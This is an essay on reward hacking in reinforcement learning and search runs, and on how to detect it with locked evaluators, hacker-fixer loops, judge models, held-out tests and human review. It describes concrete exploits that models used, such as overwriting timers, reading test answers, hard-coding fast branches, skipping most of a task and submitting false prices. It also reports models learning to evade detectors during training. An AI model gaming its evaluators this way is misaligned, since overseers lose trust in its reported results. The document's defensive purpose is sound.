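A model can exploit an evaluator through a trick that works on one problem, or through a general habit of trying to work out what the evaluator rewards. *Physics of RL* proposes that more varied reinforcement learning makes the general habit more likely. In its mathematical toy model, this habit can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, provided that the training is varied enough.

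A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose *T* training steps are divided equally among M problems, and each step multiplies the odds of every strategy that works on the current problem by e^g. A general strategy benefits from all *T* steps, and a trick for one problem benefits from only T/M. On that problem, the ratio between the two changes from its starting value by the factor

exp(g · T · (1 − 1/M)).

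If the specific trick starts out 1,000 times as common as the general strategy and g·T = 10, training on ten problems makes the general strategy about eight times as common as the trick. With one problem, both grow by the same factor, so the trick stays 1,000 times as common. A single-problem run should therefore mostly reinforce exploits specific to its evaluator, such as a fast branch for the benchmark's input sizes.

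The evidence on varied training fits this prediction but doesn't show that variety is the cause. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one training run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted. Liu and colleagues trained a model on the real regulations and tested it on the synthetic and fictional ones. Its best version found over 15 percentage points more loopholes than models trained directly on those environments. Some of that difference may come from choosing the best of several versions.

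Two facts weaken the prediction for a single problem. First, the starting model has usually been through varied reinforcement learning already, so a general habit of seeking reward may not be rare at the start. Second, training on one problem can teach skills that work on others, as it did for Wang and colleagues' circle-packing model. An exploit learned on one kernel task, such as overwriting the timer, would also work on many others.

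Whether updating the weights adds to the exploitation matters mainly to people who reuse the weights after a run. If the weights are discarded, an exploit can do harm only through the solution. If they are kept, tests for general reward-seeking could miss a trick that the policy uses only when the same evaluator scores it again.

### A matched experiment

Two of the TTT-Discover variants compared on TriMul differ only in whether they trained the model, so comparing them could show whether updating the weights adds to the exploitation. But the existing comparison measured running times, not exploits.

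To settle the question, researchers could repeat this comparison with an evaluator that has known flaws, such as a timer that misses work on a second stream. They would also score every rollout with a corrected evaluator, but not feed those scores back to the run. They could then record when the first exploit appears, how quickly exploits spread and whether the run's highest-scoring solution is an exploit.

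Experiments should compare training with frozen-weight search at the same true score as well as after the same number of rollouts. A trained policy may produce more exploits only because it has reached better solutions, and a longer search with frozen weights might produce just as many by the time it reaches equally good ones.

Training also changes the solutions stored in the buffer, so a further test is needed to separate their effect from that of the weights. After each run, the researchers could start the trained model with an empty buffer and give the original model the buffer from the trained run. If the trained model produces more exploits than the original model when both start with an empty buffer, the weights have retained the exploits. If the original model produces exploits only when it has the trained run's buffer, the stored solutions are enough to cause them without the updated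 weights.

The experiment needs many runs because the rollouts within a run build on each other, so they aren't independent evidence. If an exploit won 30% of frozen runs and 50% of trained ones, researchers would need about 93 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At about $500 per run, those 186 runs would cost $93,000. A smaller model would be cheaper, but it might not find the same flaws.

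## Checking the winning solution by machine

Exploits have to be kept out of the final answer whether or not training makes them more common, and automatic checks can do much of this. They help most when they run before a solution is rewarded, because an exploit that never earns a reward can't change the weights or be used to generate other solutions.

### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

Before the run starts, the person in charge can prevent candidate solutions from changing the evaluator or reading the test data. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measured the effect of these restrictions. Language model agents with frozen weights tried to improve machine learning programs for predicting credit risk, classifying images and recognising the sentiment of sentences. Each agent worked in a folder that held the training program, the test data and the evaluator, so it could edit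 the evaluator to report a better score or read the test answers and use them in training.

A scripted attacker tried both in 120 runs for each model and level of protection. The outcome never varied within a level.

| Protection | Tampering succeeded | Leakage succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| A clean copy of the evaluator computes the score | 0% | 100% |
| The training program cannot read test data | 100% | 0% |
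| Both | 0% | 0% |

Agents that had no instruction to cheat edited the evaluator in half of their runs and never read the test data. The clean copy made all these edits useless. The rate is weak evidence about other systems, because both models, TinyLlama and an early Qwen model, are small and old, and there were only two agent designs. A rate of one half could mean that one design always edited the evaluator and the other never did.

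Using the clean copy lengthened these agents' median run by 25% to 31%. For a control agent that changed nothing, full protection added only about 2%.

Locking the evaluator doesn't help if it has a flaw, because the clean copy has the same flaw. Locking also fails if the candidate runs in the same process as the clean evaluator and can overwrite its timer. Atinafu and Cohen add that their system, which watches file access from inside the training program, can miss files that a second program reads for the training program.

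Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a checklist for users of AlphaEvolve, recommends putting the scoring code in a separate file that the model can't see. It also recommends parsing each program and rejecting it if it uses functions that reach the operating system, inspect running code or execute text as code. This filter would have stopped the CloudCast programs that traced their way back to the evaluator, at least in their obvious form. It takes almost no compute, but it also rejects programs that use those functions for harmless purposes.

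### Attacking the evaluator before the run does

Models can exploit an evaluator even when its code is hidden. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* reports an audit of 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks in which agents work at the command line. Three frozen models received each task description and an instruction to pass the check without doing the task, but could not see the evaluator's code. They found exploits for 323 tasks (16%). One task was to set up a virtual display with three resolutions. Some agents replaced the program that lists the resolutions with a script that printed the three expected lines.

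The hacker-fixer loop looks for such exploits in advance and repairs the evaluator. In each round, a "hacker" model reads the evaluator's source and gets up to three attempts to pass without solving the task. A "fixer" model then changes the evaluator to reject the exploit. Finally, a "solver" attempts the task legitimately, and the change takes effect only if the solver passes. Fixers also share patches between tasks that use the same evaluation software.

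The researchers ran the loop with Gemini 3 Flash and tested the repaired evaluators against stronger models. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro descriptions of the known exploits from public reports and had it try to carry them out. The table shows the share of attempts that passed.

| Attempts | Original evaluator | Repaired evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, known exploits | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro's own attacks | 76% | 0% |
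| KernelBench, Claude Opus 4.7's own attacks | 61% | 0% |
| KernelBench, Gemini's legitimate solutions | 98% | 98% |
| Terminal Bench, known exploits | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench, Gemini's own attacks | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal Bench, Gemini's legitimate solutions | 76% | 65% |

The main drawback is that a repaired evaluator may reject good solutions. The final evaluator that the loop produced for KernelBench initially rejected every legitimate kernel. To save time, the researchers had used a single reference solution as the solver, and it didn't call PyTorch's standard function for loading custom GPU code. The fixer blocked that function along with the exploits, and the reference solution still passed. The 98% in the table is the result after a further repair, for which the fixer was given legitimate solutions that its evaluator had rejected.

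On Terminal Bench, a model served as the solver, but the pass rate still fell by 11 percentage points. In one task, the fixer compared a program's gradients with a reference's, which also rejected legitimate solutions that changed the objective. Over-strict evaluators are especially harmful in a search for records, because a record-setting solution is likely to differ from anything the solver tried.

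The zeros for KernelBench do not rule out exploits that are rare or that give only a small speed-up. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if it reported a speed-up of at least 12 times, a threshold they chose to exclude kernels that merely used lower precision. A false TriMul record needs a speed-up of only a few per cent, which these tests would not have counted. Also, even if the 133 attempts at known exploits were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.2%, and a run with 25,600 rollouts can find far rarer exploits.

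An evaluator can still be exploitable after the hacker stops finding new exploits. In one test, the hacker couldn't read the evaluator's source and the fixers didn't share patches. The loop stopped after two rounds because the hacker had found nothing more, but 52% of the known exploits still worked. When the hacker could read the source and the fixers still didn't share patches, only 2% worked. This second setup is the closest match to a single-problem run, which usually has no related tasks to borrow patches from.

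Reading the source also led to an exploit that nobody had listed. KernelBench calculates speed-up by dividing the reference program's running time by the kernel's. One hacker's kernel searched the computer's memory for the reference program and made it do extra work, which produced a reported speed-up of 93,862 times. This trick did not appear in any of 49 attempts without the source. It can't work when the reward depends only on the kernel's own running time, as TriMul's does. But some flaws can't be fixed by changing the evaluator. For example, one Terminal Bench task asks for a file to be securely erased, but inside the test environment secure erasure looks the same as ordinary deletion.

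### Reading candidates while the run continues

Some exploits will survive these preparations, so a second model can inspect candidates during the run. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (May 2026) describes Vesper, a frozen-model search that does this. After the evaluator scores a program, a separate agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Vesper excludes flagged programs from the pool of possible parents.

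The test problem was to pack 26 circles into a square. Each condition had two runs of 40 million tokens. In some runs, the agents could also look up the results of earlier attempts. To compare the runs without the check, the researchers discarded all scores above 3 afterwards.

| Searching model | Access to earlier results | Candidates flagged | Best score with check | Best score without check, up to 3 |
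|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

The paper concludes that more capable models exploit the evaluator more. Its evidence comes from two models on one problem, and the agent that flagged exploits ran on GPT-5.1-codex-mini, which might overlook its own exploits. The weaker model's results without the check support the zeros, since its highest score stayed near 2.636 and no crude exploit won. But the trend may not be general. In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones exploited a fixed set of programming problems less. They caution that exploitation may simply have moved to harder tasks.

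Without the check, the stronger model's highest score exceeded 10 billion, so an exploit would have become the final answer. Once exploits are excluded, however, the best score without the check was never lower than with it. The paper states that the check improved the stronger model's search, but these scores don't show that. It attributes the weaker model's lower scores with the check to the overhead of checking, but the check reduced that model's number of candidates by only 3% to 8%, compared with about a quarter for the stronger model. With two runs per condition, chance is at least as likely to explain the weaker model's lower scores.

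On this problem, a simple ceiling on the score would have caught the same absurd winners almost for free. The areas of the circles add up to at most 1, so the squares of the radii add up to at most 1/π. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the 26 radii is then at most

√(26/π) ≈ 2.88,

and any higher score is false. Neither the ceiling nor a reader looking for obvious cheating would necessarily notice a small violation. The best score of 2.63599 is about 0.000007 above the 2.635983 that other systems report. It may be a real improvement, but overlaps of less than 0.0000005 would be enough to produce the difference, so it needs an exact check.

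Many problems have no known maximum score, and in those cases an exploit can dominate the search. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) examined 600 frozen-model searches on five tasks. In one task, programs had to schedule 300 database transactions for high throughput. The highest-scoring program reached five times the baseline by scheduling only three of them. In the worst affected search, the 69 best distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates got the score it produced.

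A check that protects only the final answer needs to examine few programs. In their audit of the finished searches, Oved and colleagues re-ran a program only if it would have beaten the best valid one so far. That took about six re-runs per search instead of 200. If scores arrived in random order, the expected number of record-setters among N candidates would be

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N,

which is 5.9 for N = 200 and 10.7 for N = 25,600. A search that keeps improving sets more records, and every exploit that outscores the best valid solution needs checking too.

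Protecting the search takes more work than checking only the winning solution. TTT-Discover stores the two best solutions from each of its eight groups of 64, so an automated checker would have to examine at least 16 solutions per step, or 800 over the 50-step run. When the checker rejects a solution, the next-best one takes its place and must be checked too. If the run updates the model's weights, these checks must happen before each gradient step.

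*Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes a check of this kind in reinforcement learning on a range of machine learning tasks. It reports that the models had learned tricks such as shuffling the sample answers and submitting them. OpenAI's o3-mini then read each program before it ran, and any program it judged to be cheating received a reward of −0.5 without running. When a detector's verdict affects the reward, training also optimises the model to pass the detector. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that a small model learned to evade such detectors during training.

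### Measuring again and searching the code

The first step after the run is to measure the winner again to rule out luck. This takes only a few more evaluations, but the number of repeats should depend on the program. Gallego repeated the full scoring procedure eight times for four of his starting kernels. The scores of three varied by 0.1% to 0.6%. The scores of the fourth, a number-theoretic transform that took a millisecond or less, varied by about 10%, so a measured gain of 5% on that task could easily be noise.

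In its checklist, Google Cloud recommends running a program twice on the same input and comparing the outputs, which catches programs that rely on lucky random numbers. A program that returns a stored answer passes this test because its output is the same every time, so it's better to change the input as well. Google Cloud also considers a run that ends within microseconds a sign of a hard-coded answer.

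A computer generates random test data from a number called a seed. Google Cloud advises using fixed seeds because they make scores repeatable. The repaired KernelBench evaluator instead uses unpredictable seeds so that a program can't prepare for the data. One way to get both benefits is to use a fixed but secret seed during the run and a new one for the final check.

The next check, which Gallego recommends, is to search the kernel's text for branches that compare a parameter with a fixed value. This takes seconds, and in his study it found every winning kernel that exploited the benchmark through an explicit branch. But two of the nine kernels that weren't optimized for the held-out case had added no branch, including the carry-less multiplication kernel that ran at a third of its original speed. The search also doesn't show whether a constant is wrong.

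A match is only a reason to read the code, since some kernels list the permitted values and handle all of them properly. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) describes a two-stage check for a benchmark in which agents must rewrite a program without copying it. A pattern search first looks for signs of cheating, such as download commands. Claude Sonnet 5 then reads the matches along with the task's rules and decides whether the agent tried to cheat.

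### Choosing held-out cases

A held-out check takes one more evaluation per case, plus the work of choosing cases the program couldn't have been tailored to. Gallego derived rules for choosing them from his failures. The first is to search the task description for the held-out case before the run. After three of his descriptions had included it, he added an automatic test that searches the prompt for the forbidden values. He found that instructions against specialising were no substitute, since the sumcheck kernel was specialised even though it met its instructions exactly.

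Held-out cases should also not come from a short public list, such as the standard cryptographic moduli, because a model may have memorised every value in training. Problem sizes are harder to list, but the usual ones are still predictable. Two of Gallego's held-out checks caught specialised kernels only because they used sizes of 192 and 1,536, and the models had written the kernels for powers of two. Other useful cases changed the distribution of the data, made the kernel call the same subroutine many more times, or required arithmetic that the measured cases never ran.

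The held-out check should measure the same quantity as the reward. A check of correctness alone would have passed all nine kernels that weren't optimized for the held-out case, although eight of them ran slower than the original. Comparing the held-out gain with the measured gain also helps, because a kernel can pass and still lose most of its advantage, as Opus's bucket kernel did.

A solution may fail the check because the held-out case leaves no room for a gain, so researchers need to explain the failure before discarding the solution. Gallego therefore recommends reporting the cause of each failure along with the failure rate.

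Using the held-out scores to choose among the finalists also brings back some bias, as with repeated timing, so the winner then needs to be tested on further cases.

### Rescoring with an evaluator the run never used

If the evaluator misjudges every case in the same way, new cases don't help, and someone has to score the solution with different software. For the transaction task, Oved and colleagues re-ran the programs and counted how many of the 300 transactions each schedule included. With this check, one search method's apparent advantage over independent sampling fell from 5.06 times to 1.02 times. Ma and colleagues had set aside a transaction-scheduling task in their HarnessTTT experiments without giving a reason. If their evaluator has the same flaw, the first thing to look for would be schedules with missing transactions.

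The CloudCast simulator has a subtler flaw. It calculates a plan's cost from price data the program submits, not from the real network's prices. A plan can deliver all the data, pass a completeness check and still appear to cost a fraction of its true price. Rerunning the program in the same simulator reproduces the false cost exactly. Oved and colleagues found the exploit by comparing the submitted network with the real one. The score alone would hardly have raised suspicion, because the exploit's gain was modest. One such program had the best score across all runs of a search method, and removing it reduced that method's advantage over independent sampling from 8% to 5%.

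The second evaluator has to differ from the first in whatever part might be flawed. A contest's official platform can serve as the second evaluator, and exact arithmetic or a formal proof can check a mathematical construction. Most of the work is in writing and testing the new evaluator, and recording more during the run can avoid some of it. Oved and colleagues note that storing one number per candidate, the share of the task it completed, would have made all their re-runs unnecessary.

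Two evaluators can also disagree when there has been no cheating. In Atinafu and Cohen's experiments, the reported and reference scores differed in 7 of 120 runs with one model and 4 of 120 with the other, even though the control agent had changed nothing. They treat such differences as inconclusive unless there is separate evidence of tampering or leakage.

### What an exploit leaves visible

Two studies appear to conflict on which checks to trust. Gabor and colleagues found that having a language model read the code worked very well in clear cases and that held-out tests added little. In Gallego's kernel study, held-out tests were decisive, and code reading missed the worst failures.

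The first study used 154 difficult programming problems. The researchers held back 30% of the test cases, up to ten per problem, and agents could read and edit the rest. A judge model received the problem statement and the final code. On the problems with clear rules, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 matched all the human labels, and GPT-5 had one false positive.

The held-out tests were less accurate. Fourteen programs passed the visible tests but failed the held-out ones. Seven of these were exploits and three used incomplete shortcuts, but the other four were legitimate attempts that were too slow or missed a special case. Three more programs that used shortcuts passed all the tests.

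Both results make sense given what a reader can see of each kind of exploit. A program that lists answers instead of computing them looks wrong to any reader who knows the problem. So does a program Claude wrote for one of these tasks, which tried every possibility for small inputs and printed 0 for large ones. That program could still pass both the visible and the held-out tests if 0 was the right answer for most large inputs in the collection, because the held-out tests were a random sample from the same collection as the visible ones.

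Every line of the slow carry-less multiplication kernel is correct, and the optimisation is normal. The source does not look like cheating, but a single timing in the held-out mode reveals the slowdown. Gallego's held-out cases were also more demanding than a random sample, because he deliberately changed parameters that a kernel might depend on. Code reading is therefore better for finding exploits in a program's logic, and held-out tests are better for finding those that appear only under different conditions.

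A judge model also needs to see how solutions are scored. Gabor and colleagues' judges didn't see the test cases, and when an agent had written code to match an incorrect test case, GPT-5 classified the code as an honest mistake. *BenchShield* (2026) gave a model only the task, a record of the agent's actions and the final result. The model was right 36% of the time, which is worse than guessing. It missed 65% of the exploits and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the legitimate runs. The paper points out that the evaluator's source shows which actions could affect the score, and the scoring records show which ones did. A judge should therefore have access to both, even when the policy does not.

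Comparing records of agents' work also helps a model detect exploits. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) tested models on 517 such records, with 54 types of exploit. GPT-5.2 detected 45% of exploits when it saw one record at a time and 63% when it could compare several. Exploits that depended on the meaning of the task were harder to detect than those visible in the syntax. A single-problem run produces thousands of attempts at the same task, so a judge always has other attempts to compare with the winner.

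Even a good judge makes too many errors to be used alone in a long run. Over all the problems, including those with faulty or ambiguous tests, GPT-5 wrongly flagged about 1% of legitimate programs and missed two of twelve exploits. Twelve is a small sample, and the researchers reviewed mainly programs that some detector had flagged, so they may have missed other exploits. At these rates, the judge would wrongly reject about 256 of 25,600 legitimate solutions. If a run contained ten different exploits and the judge had a one-in-six chance of missing each, it would miss at least one 84% of the time.

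### Matching checks to exploits

The table shows which checks can prevent or find each exploit. Some entries are based on the cases above, and others follow from how the exploit works. Repeated measurement has no column because it exposes none of these exploits.

| Exploit | Locked evaluator | Text search | Model reads the code | Held-out cases | Different evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the evaluator or timer | Prevents it | Often | Usually | No, if the same evaluator scores them | Yes, if the program cannot reach it |
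| Reads the test answers | Prevents it | Often | Usually | Yes, if the new answers are out of reach | Yes, if the answers are out of reach |
| Leaves out most of the task | No | No | Usually | No | Yes, if it checks completeness |
| Submits false prices or other data | No | No | Sometimes | No | Yes, if it uses the real data |
| Returns a stored output when timed | No | Sometimes | Usually | No | Yes, if it checks the timed outputs |
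| Has a fast branch for the measured cases | No | Yes | Usually | Yes, if the branch does not cover them | Only with new cases |
| Is slow in an unmeasured mode, with no special branch | No | No | Rarely | Yes, if they time that mode | Only with new cases |
| Has an error in code that no test ran | No | No | Rarely | Yes, if they run that code | Only with new cases |
| Uses up a loose tolerance | No | No | Sometimes | No | Yes, if it is exact or stricter |

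## Checking the winning solution by human review

Automatic checks can only test for problems that somebody anticipated, but an expert who examines the winning solution may also notice others, including a reward that measures the wrong thing. Yuksekgonul and colleagues asked outside experts to review TTT-Discover's results in mathematics, kernel programming and biology, and printed the reviews word for word.

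### What the three reviews established

Davide Torlo, a mathematician at La Sapienza University in Rome, reviewed the bounds for the minimum overlap problem and the first autocorrelation inequality. He describes how to verify them by recalculating each bound from its step function and checking the problem's conditions. He doesn't report doing the calculation, but that hardly matters, because the functions are public and anyone can run it. His expertise is more useful for confirming that these numbers bound the constants in the original problems, which a recalculation can't show.

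Three organisers of the GPU MODE competition, Matej Sirovatka, Alex Zhang and Mark Saroufim, reviewed the TriMul kernel. They confirmed that it fits the problem's definition and tolerances, and explained why it beats the human entries. The best human kernels follow a similar plan, but most human entries don't merge some of the more complex operations. This explanation is stronger evidence against an exploit than the confirmation alone, because a kernel that skipped work or distorted the timing would run faster than its visible optimisations could make it. The organisers didn't estimate how much time each change saves, so they could have missed a small unexplained gain.

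Reviewers also have to know the rules of the task. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab lists calling a ready-made library such as cuBLAS instead of writing a kernel as a common form of reward hacking on KernelBench. The TriMul kernel uses cuBLAS for its largest multiplications, and the organisers approve because cuBLAS is hard to outperform. A reviewer who applied KernelBench's standard might have objected.

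The biologist Eric Sun found the denoising method simple, consistent with the smoothing idea behind MAGIC, and better on the key metrics. But he doubted that better metrics always help biologists learn something new. He said such insight is often hard to quantify and therefore hard to benchmark, which means nobody can simply add it to the reward.

The scores did not show the issue Sun raised or the numerical instability that the organisers warned 16-bit storage could cause in full workloads. In both cases, the experts considered whether the solution would suit its intended use, which the evaluator did not measure.

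The reviewers in all three cases knew where the solutions came from, and the researchers chose which solutions to show them, so none of the reviews was a blind search for exploits. The GPU MODE organisers were not fully independent, as the paper thanks them for their support during the project. No reviewer describes trying to break the evaluator.

The same organisers have since shown that such attempts are necessary. *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, which they wrote with Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, reports that several exploits got past the verifier in open kernel competitions, where the evaluation code is public. These ranged from manipulated timers to physically impossible scores. KernelGuard, their additional layer of protection, starts from checks based on expert knowledge and already runs in live competitions.

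### How well people detect exploits

Most studies that compare people with language models use the human labels to test the model. They measure how often people and models agree, but not how many exploits people miss.

The largest comparison is in *hacktrace* (2026), which studies reward hacking during code generation. An annotator from outside the research team labelled 305 coding attempts without seeing the existing labels. The annotator used a language model to help read the code but made every decision themselves. Their labels matched the existing ones on whether an attempt used a shortcut in 97% of cases, but on the exact type of shortcut in only 78.5%. Of the nine disagreements about shortcut use, two were mistakes by the model judge, which had flagged programs that always print the same output even though that output was correct for every possible input. Five concerned edits to the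 test file that the annotator didn't consider shortcuts, and the last two were borderline.

Agreement is lower on difficult cases. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks and uses two language models as judges. The judges agreed with each other on 93.6% of all runs. The researchers then collected human labels, mainly for hard cases, and each judge matched the human label in only 19 of 25. The two judges agreed with each other on 23 of these cases, but the human label differed from theirs in 5 of them. Either the judges or the human could have been wrong, but agreement between two models is not enough to settle a difficult case.

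In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), two people independently checked 120 judgements by language models, some about whether an exploit had occurred and others about whether a text openly described one. The human labels matched 91% of the models' positive judgements, and the models identified 86% of the cases that people had marked as positive. In one group of 15 prompts, both people marked 11 as describing the exploit, while the model marked 8.

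In their study of programming problems, Gabor and colleagues reviewed 27 programs by hand and only spot-checked those that no detector had flagged, so their labels can't show how many exploits human reviewers miss.

Nine of the 154 problems used by Gabor and colleagues were ambiguous, usually because the tests accepted only one of several correct answers. One problem asks for a pair of numbers. For the input 1, any pair (A, 1) is correct, but the test accepts only (20250126, 1). The three commercial coding agents hard-coded answers in 9 of 27 attempts at ambiguous problems and in 4 of 435 attempts at the others. Gabor and colleagues count these as reward hacking, but concede that some could reasonably count as harmless, since a hard-coded answer may be a correct answer to the question. They also counted a run in which Gemini edited the test script to remove its time limit, although the submitted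 program was correct under the original script. Reviewers can't resolve such cases, however carefully they read, until someone decides whether the written task or the test defines the goal.

The blind second grading in Gallego's kernel study had the same difficulty. The two graders, both language models, agreed with a kappa of 0.62, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Five of their six disagreements concerned borderline cases, such as whether a small slowdown was overfitting or noise. The sixth revealed that the first grader had mistakenly grouped a real improvement with kernels that exploited a disclosed test case.

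To measure what human reviewers miss, researchers would need solutions that another method has already shown to work or fail. Gallego has released the complete records of his searches, so researchers could give experts the 53 winning kernels without the held-out results and count how many of the failures the experts find.

### Scores that prompt someone to read the code

People often find an exploit because a score looks too good. In *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran*, an AI agent called Twinkle describes its own entry in a GPU MODE competition, which took 1,203 microseconds while the runner-up took 7,100. The agent's owner saw the ranking and asked how this was possible. The program had relied on cached results, and its file name contained the word "reuse". The entry is no longer on the leaderboard.

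Outsiders can also review solutions that a team publishes. Import AI reports that a Twitter user found Sakana AI's memory exploit this way. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* quotes the company's statement that its system could find other new exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Reviewers who find one exploit should therefore expect more from the same run. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* describes finding the CloudCast exploit by reading programs, but doesn't report whether the unusually high scores prompted that review.

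A rough calculation can show whether a reported speed is possible. If a GPU can move 3 terabytes per second and a kernel has to read and write 3 gigabytes in total, the kernel needs at least one millisecond. A reported time of 0.2 milliseconds would mean that the kernel skipped work, data stayed in a faster cache, or the timer was wrong.

Reviewing only solutions with suspiciously high scores misses exploits whose gains are plausible. Shetty and Jain (2025) found that up to 30% of a model's attempts on GSO, a benchmark for speeding up real software, were reward hacks that the correctness tests missed. An attempt succeeds on GSO if it reaches at least 95% of the speedup that a human expert achieved, so an exploit with that speedup looks like any other success. Similarly, an exploit that gains a few per cent looks normal in a record search where real improvements are that small. Reviewers should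 therefore examine every solution that someone intends to use or publish, even if its score is ordinary.

### What reading the code misses

Some failures appear only when the program runs. To foresee the slowdown of Opus's carry-less multiplication kernel, a reviewer would have to know that the unmeasured mode exists, predict how the compiler handles it and estimate how much fast storage the result needs.

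Other errors are visible but look right. Gemini's kernel for the table-lookup proof used the hexadecimal constant 222222222, which is 5 larger than the correct value, 22222221D. The wrong number looks tidier than the right one, and the surrounding code is a standard method for fast division. A reviewer would have to divide 2⁶⁴ by the modulus and compare the result with the constant to find the mistake. GPT-5.5 used the correct constant on the same task.

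Some solutions are also too long for a person to review well. Nobody can usefully read the 30,000 heights of TTT-Discover's step function, but a short program can check them. Human review of long code is harder to replace with a calculation. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab describes submissions that contain a real GPU kernel but never call it, using a simpler routine instead. A reviewer who reads only the kernel would approve code that never runs. Gabor and colleagues expect exploits to be harder to detect in large codebases than in contest programs.

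Human review is easier when the reviewer reads only the changes. A search stores earlier solutions, so a reviewer can compare the winner with its parent and look for the step where the score jumped. In Gallego's sumcheck search, the harmful branch appeared in the fourth round, and comparing two versions would have shown it. This works less well when an exploit builds up over many small changes.

The model's own explanation is unreliable, since it revealed the purpose of the sumcheck branch but not the weakness of the carry-less multiplication kernel. Gallego's rules let graders use such explanations as supporting evidence, but not as the only basis for deciding whether a kernel is an exploit.

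### Why approval cannot be both the reward and the check

A reviewer who makes mistakes can still provide strong evidence, provided that the run has not been optimised against those mistakes. Suppose one in five record-setting solutions is an exploit, and a reviewer approves 95% of the real improvements but only 10% of the exploits. Among the approved solutions, the share of exploits is

0.2 × 0.10 / (0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 2.6%.

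The review has reduced the risk of an exploit from 20% to less than 3%. If the reviewer's approval is used as the reward, however, training favours the exploits that this reviewer accepts. If the reviewer eventually approves 95% of exploits, the same rate as for genuine solutions, 20% of approved solutions are exploits and approval provides no information about whether a solution is genuine.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) shows a model learning to exploit a language model that evaluated its solutions. The evaluator answered questions about each solution, and its answers determined the reward. Accuracy on reasoning problems rose at first. When the researchers continued training far beyond that point, the reward kept increasing while accuracy fell sharply, because the model had learned to make the evaluator answer "Yes" to wrong solutions. Giving the evaluator the correct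 answer for 1% of the prompts prevented this drop in accuracy. Stopping training early also prevented it, but left the weakness in place.

Studies of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly, provide similar evidence. Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that such training made people accept more wrong answers without making the model better at the task. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared models before and after RLHF. After training, more than 80% of answers received the top rating for satisfaction, an increase of 48% over the original model. All four kinds of misleading language it measured, including empty rhetoric and true but misleading statements, also became more common on a benchmark about marketplace advice. On political questions the increases were smaller, from about 4% to 10%.

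These results come from models trained on many prompts, mostly with answers in ordinary language. A kernel reviewer can run the code, which makes persuasion less useful. But the same problem would arise in a single-problem run if an expert's approval became part of the reward, because the model would then have thousands of rollouts in which to find whatever that expert overlooks.

Human review can affect which solution is accepted even if its verdicts are never used in training. Suppose an exploit has spread through the buffer and the 20 best solutions all use variants of it. The reviewer rejects the winner, so someone submits the next solution, and continues down the list until one passes. If each variant independently had a 10% chance of approval, the chance that at least one would pass would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The approvals aren't independent, since a reviewer who has understood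 the exploit will recognise it again. Still, it is safer to repair the evaluator after a rejection and rescore the stored solutions than to work down the list.

### A procedure for the review

The reviewer should not have worked on the run. They need the task description and its rules, the evaluator's source code, the winning solution, its parent and the previous record. They also need the scores for each test case, because an average can hide a gain that comes from only one case. Gallego's graders received more, including the held-out results and every candidate and prompt from the run. If there are several reviewers, they should not see each other's verdicts until they have finished.

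Whoever assigns the review should ask the reviewer to look for an exploit, since a request for general comments may produce only a description of the method. Including one or two known exploits among the solutions gives a rough idea of whether the reviewer can find them. The table lists questions for the reviewer, with tests to request for any that reading the code doesn't answer.

| Question | Test to request |
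|---|---|
| Is this score possible, given the known mathematical or physical limits? | Recompute the score with separate code, or time the program with another timer |
| What produces the gain, and is it enough to explain the size of the gain? | Undo that change and measure again |
| Which parts of the program ran during scoring? | Record the function calls, then run the parts that were never used |
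| Where do the constants come from? | Recalculate them from their definitions |
| Which permitted inputs did the run never measure? | Run the solution on those inputs and compare both speed and output with the original |
| What do users need that the evaluator doesn't measure? | Use the solution for its real purpose |

A new test is better than another expert opinion whenever the answer depends on how the program behaves. For the TriMul kernel, someone could run a complete protein-structure model with 16-bit and then 32-bit storage and compare the predictions. For the denoising method, biologists could check whether it helps them identify known cell types, including rare ones, more accurately than MAGIC does. Opinions are more useful for deciding the goal, such as whether users can accept a small loss of precision or whether the written task takes priority over a faulty test.

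Each verdict should cite a line of code or a measurement, as Gallego required of his graders, so that others can check it without trusting the reviewer. Reviewers should be able to answer "unclear" and name the test that would settle the question. The people who ran the search need a chance to respond, because a correct program can look like an exploit, as the programs with a constant output did. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* lets submitters challenge a finding of cheating and asks the community to report cheating that its checks missed. Outsiders can report cheating most easily when the team publishes the solution and the evaluator together.
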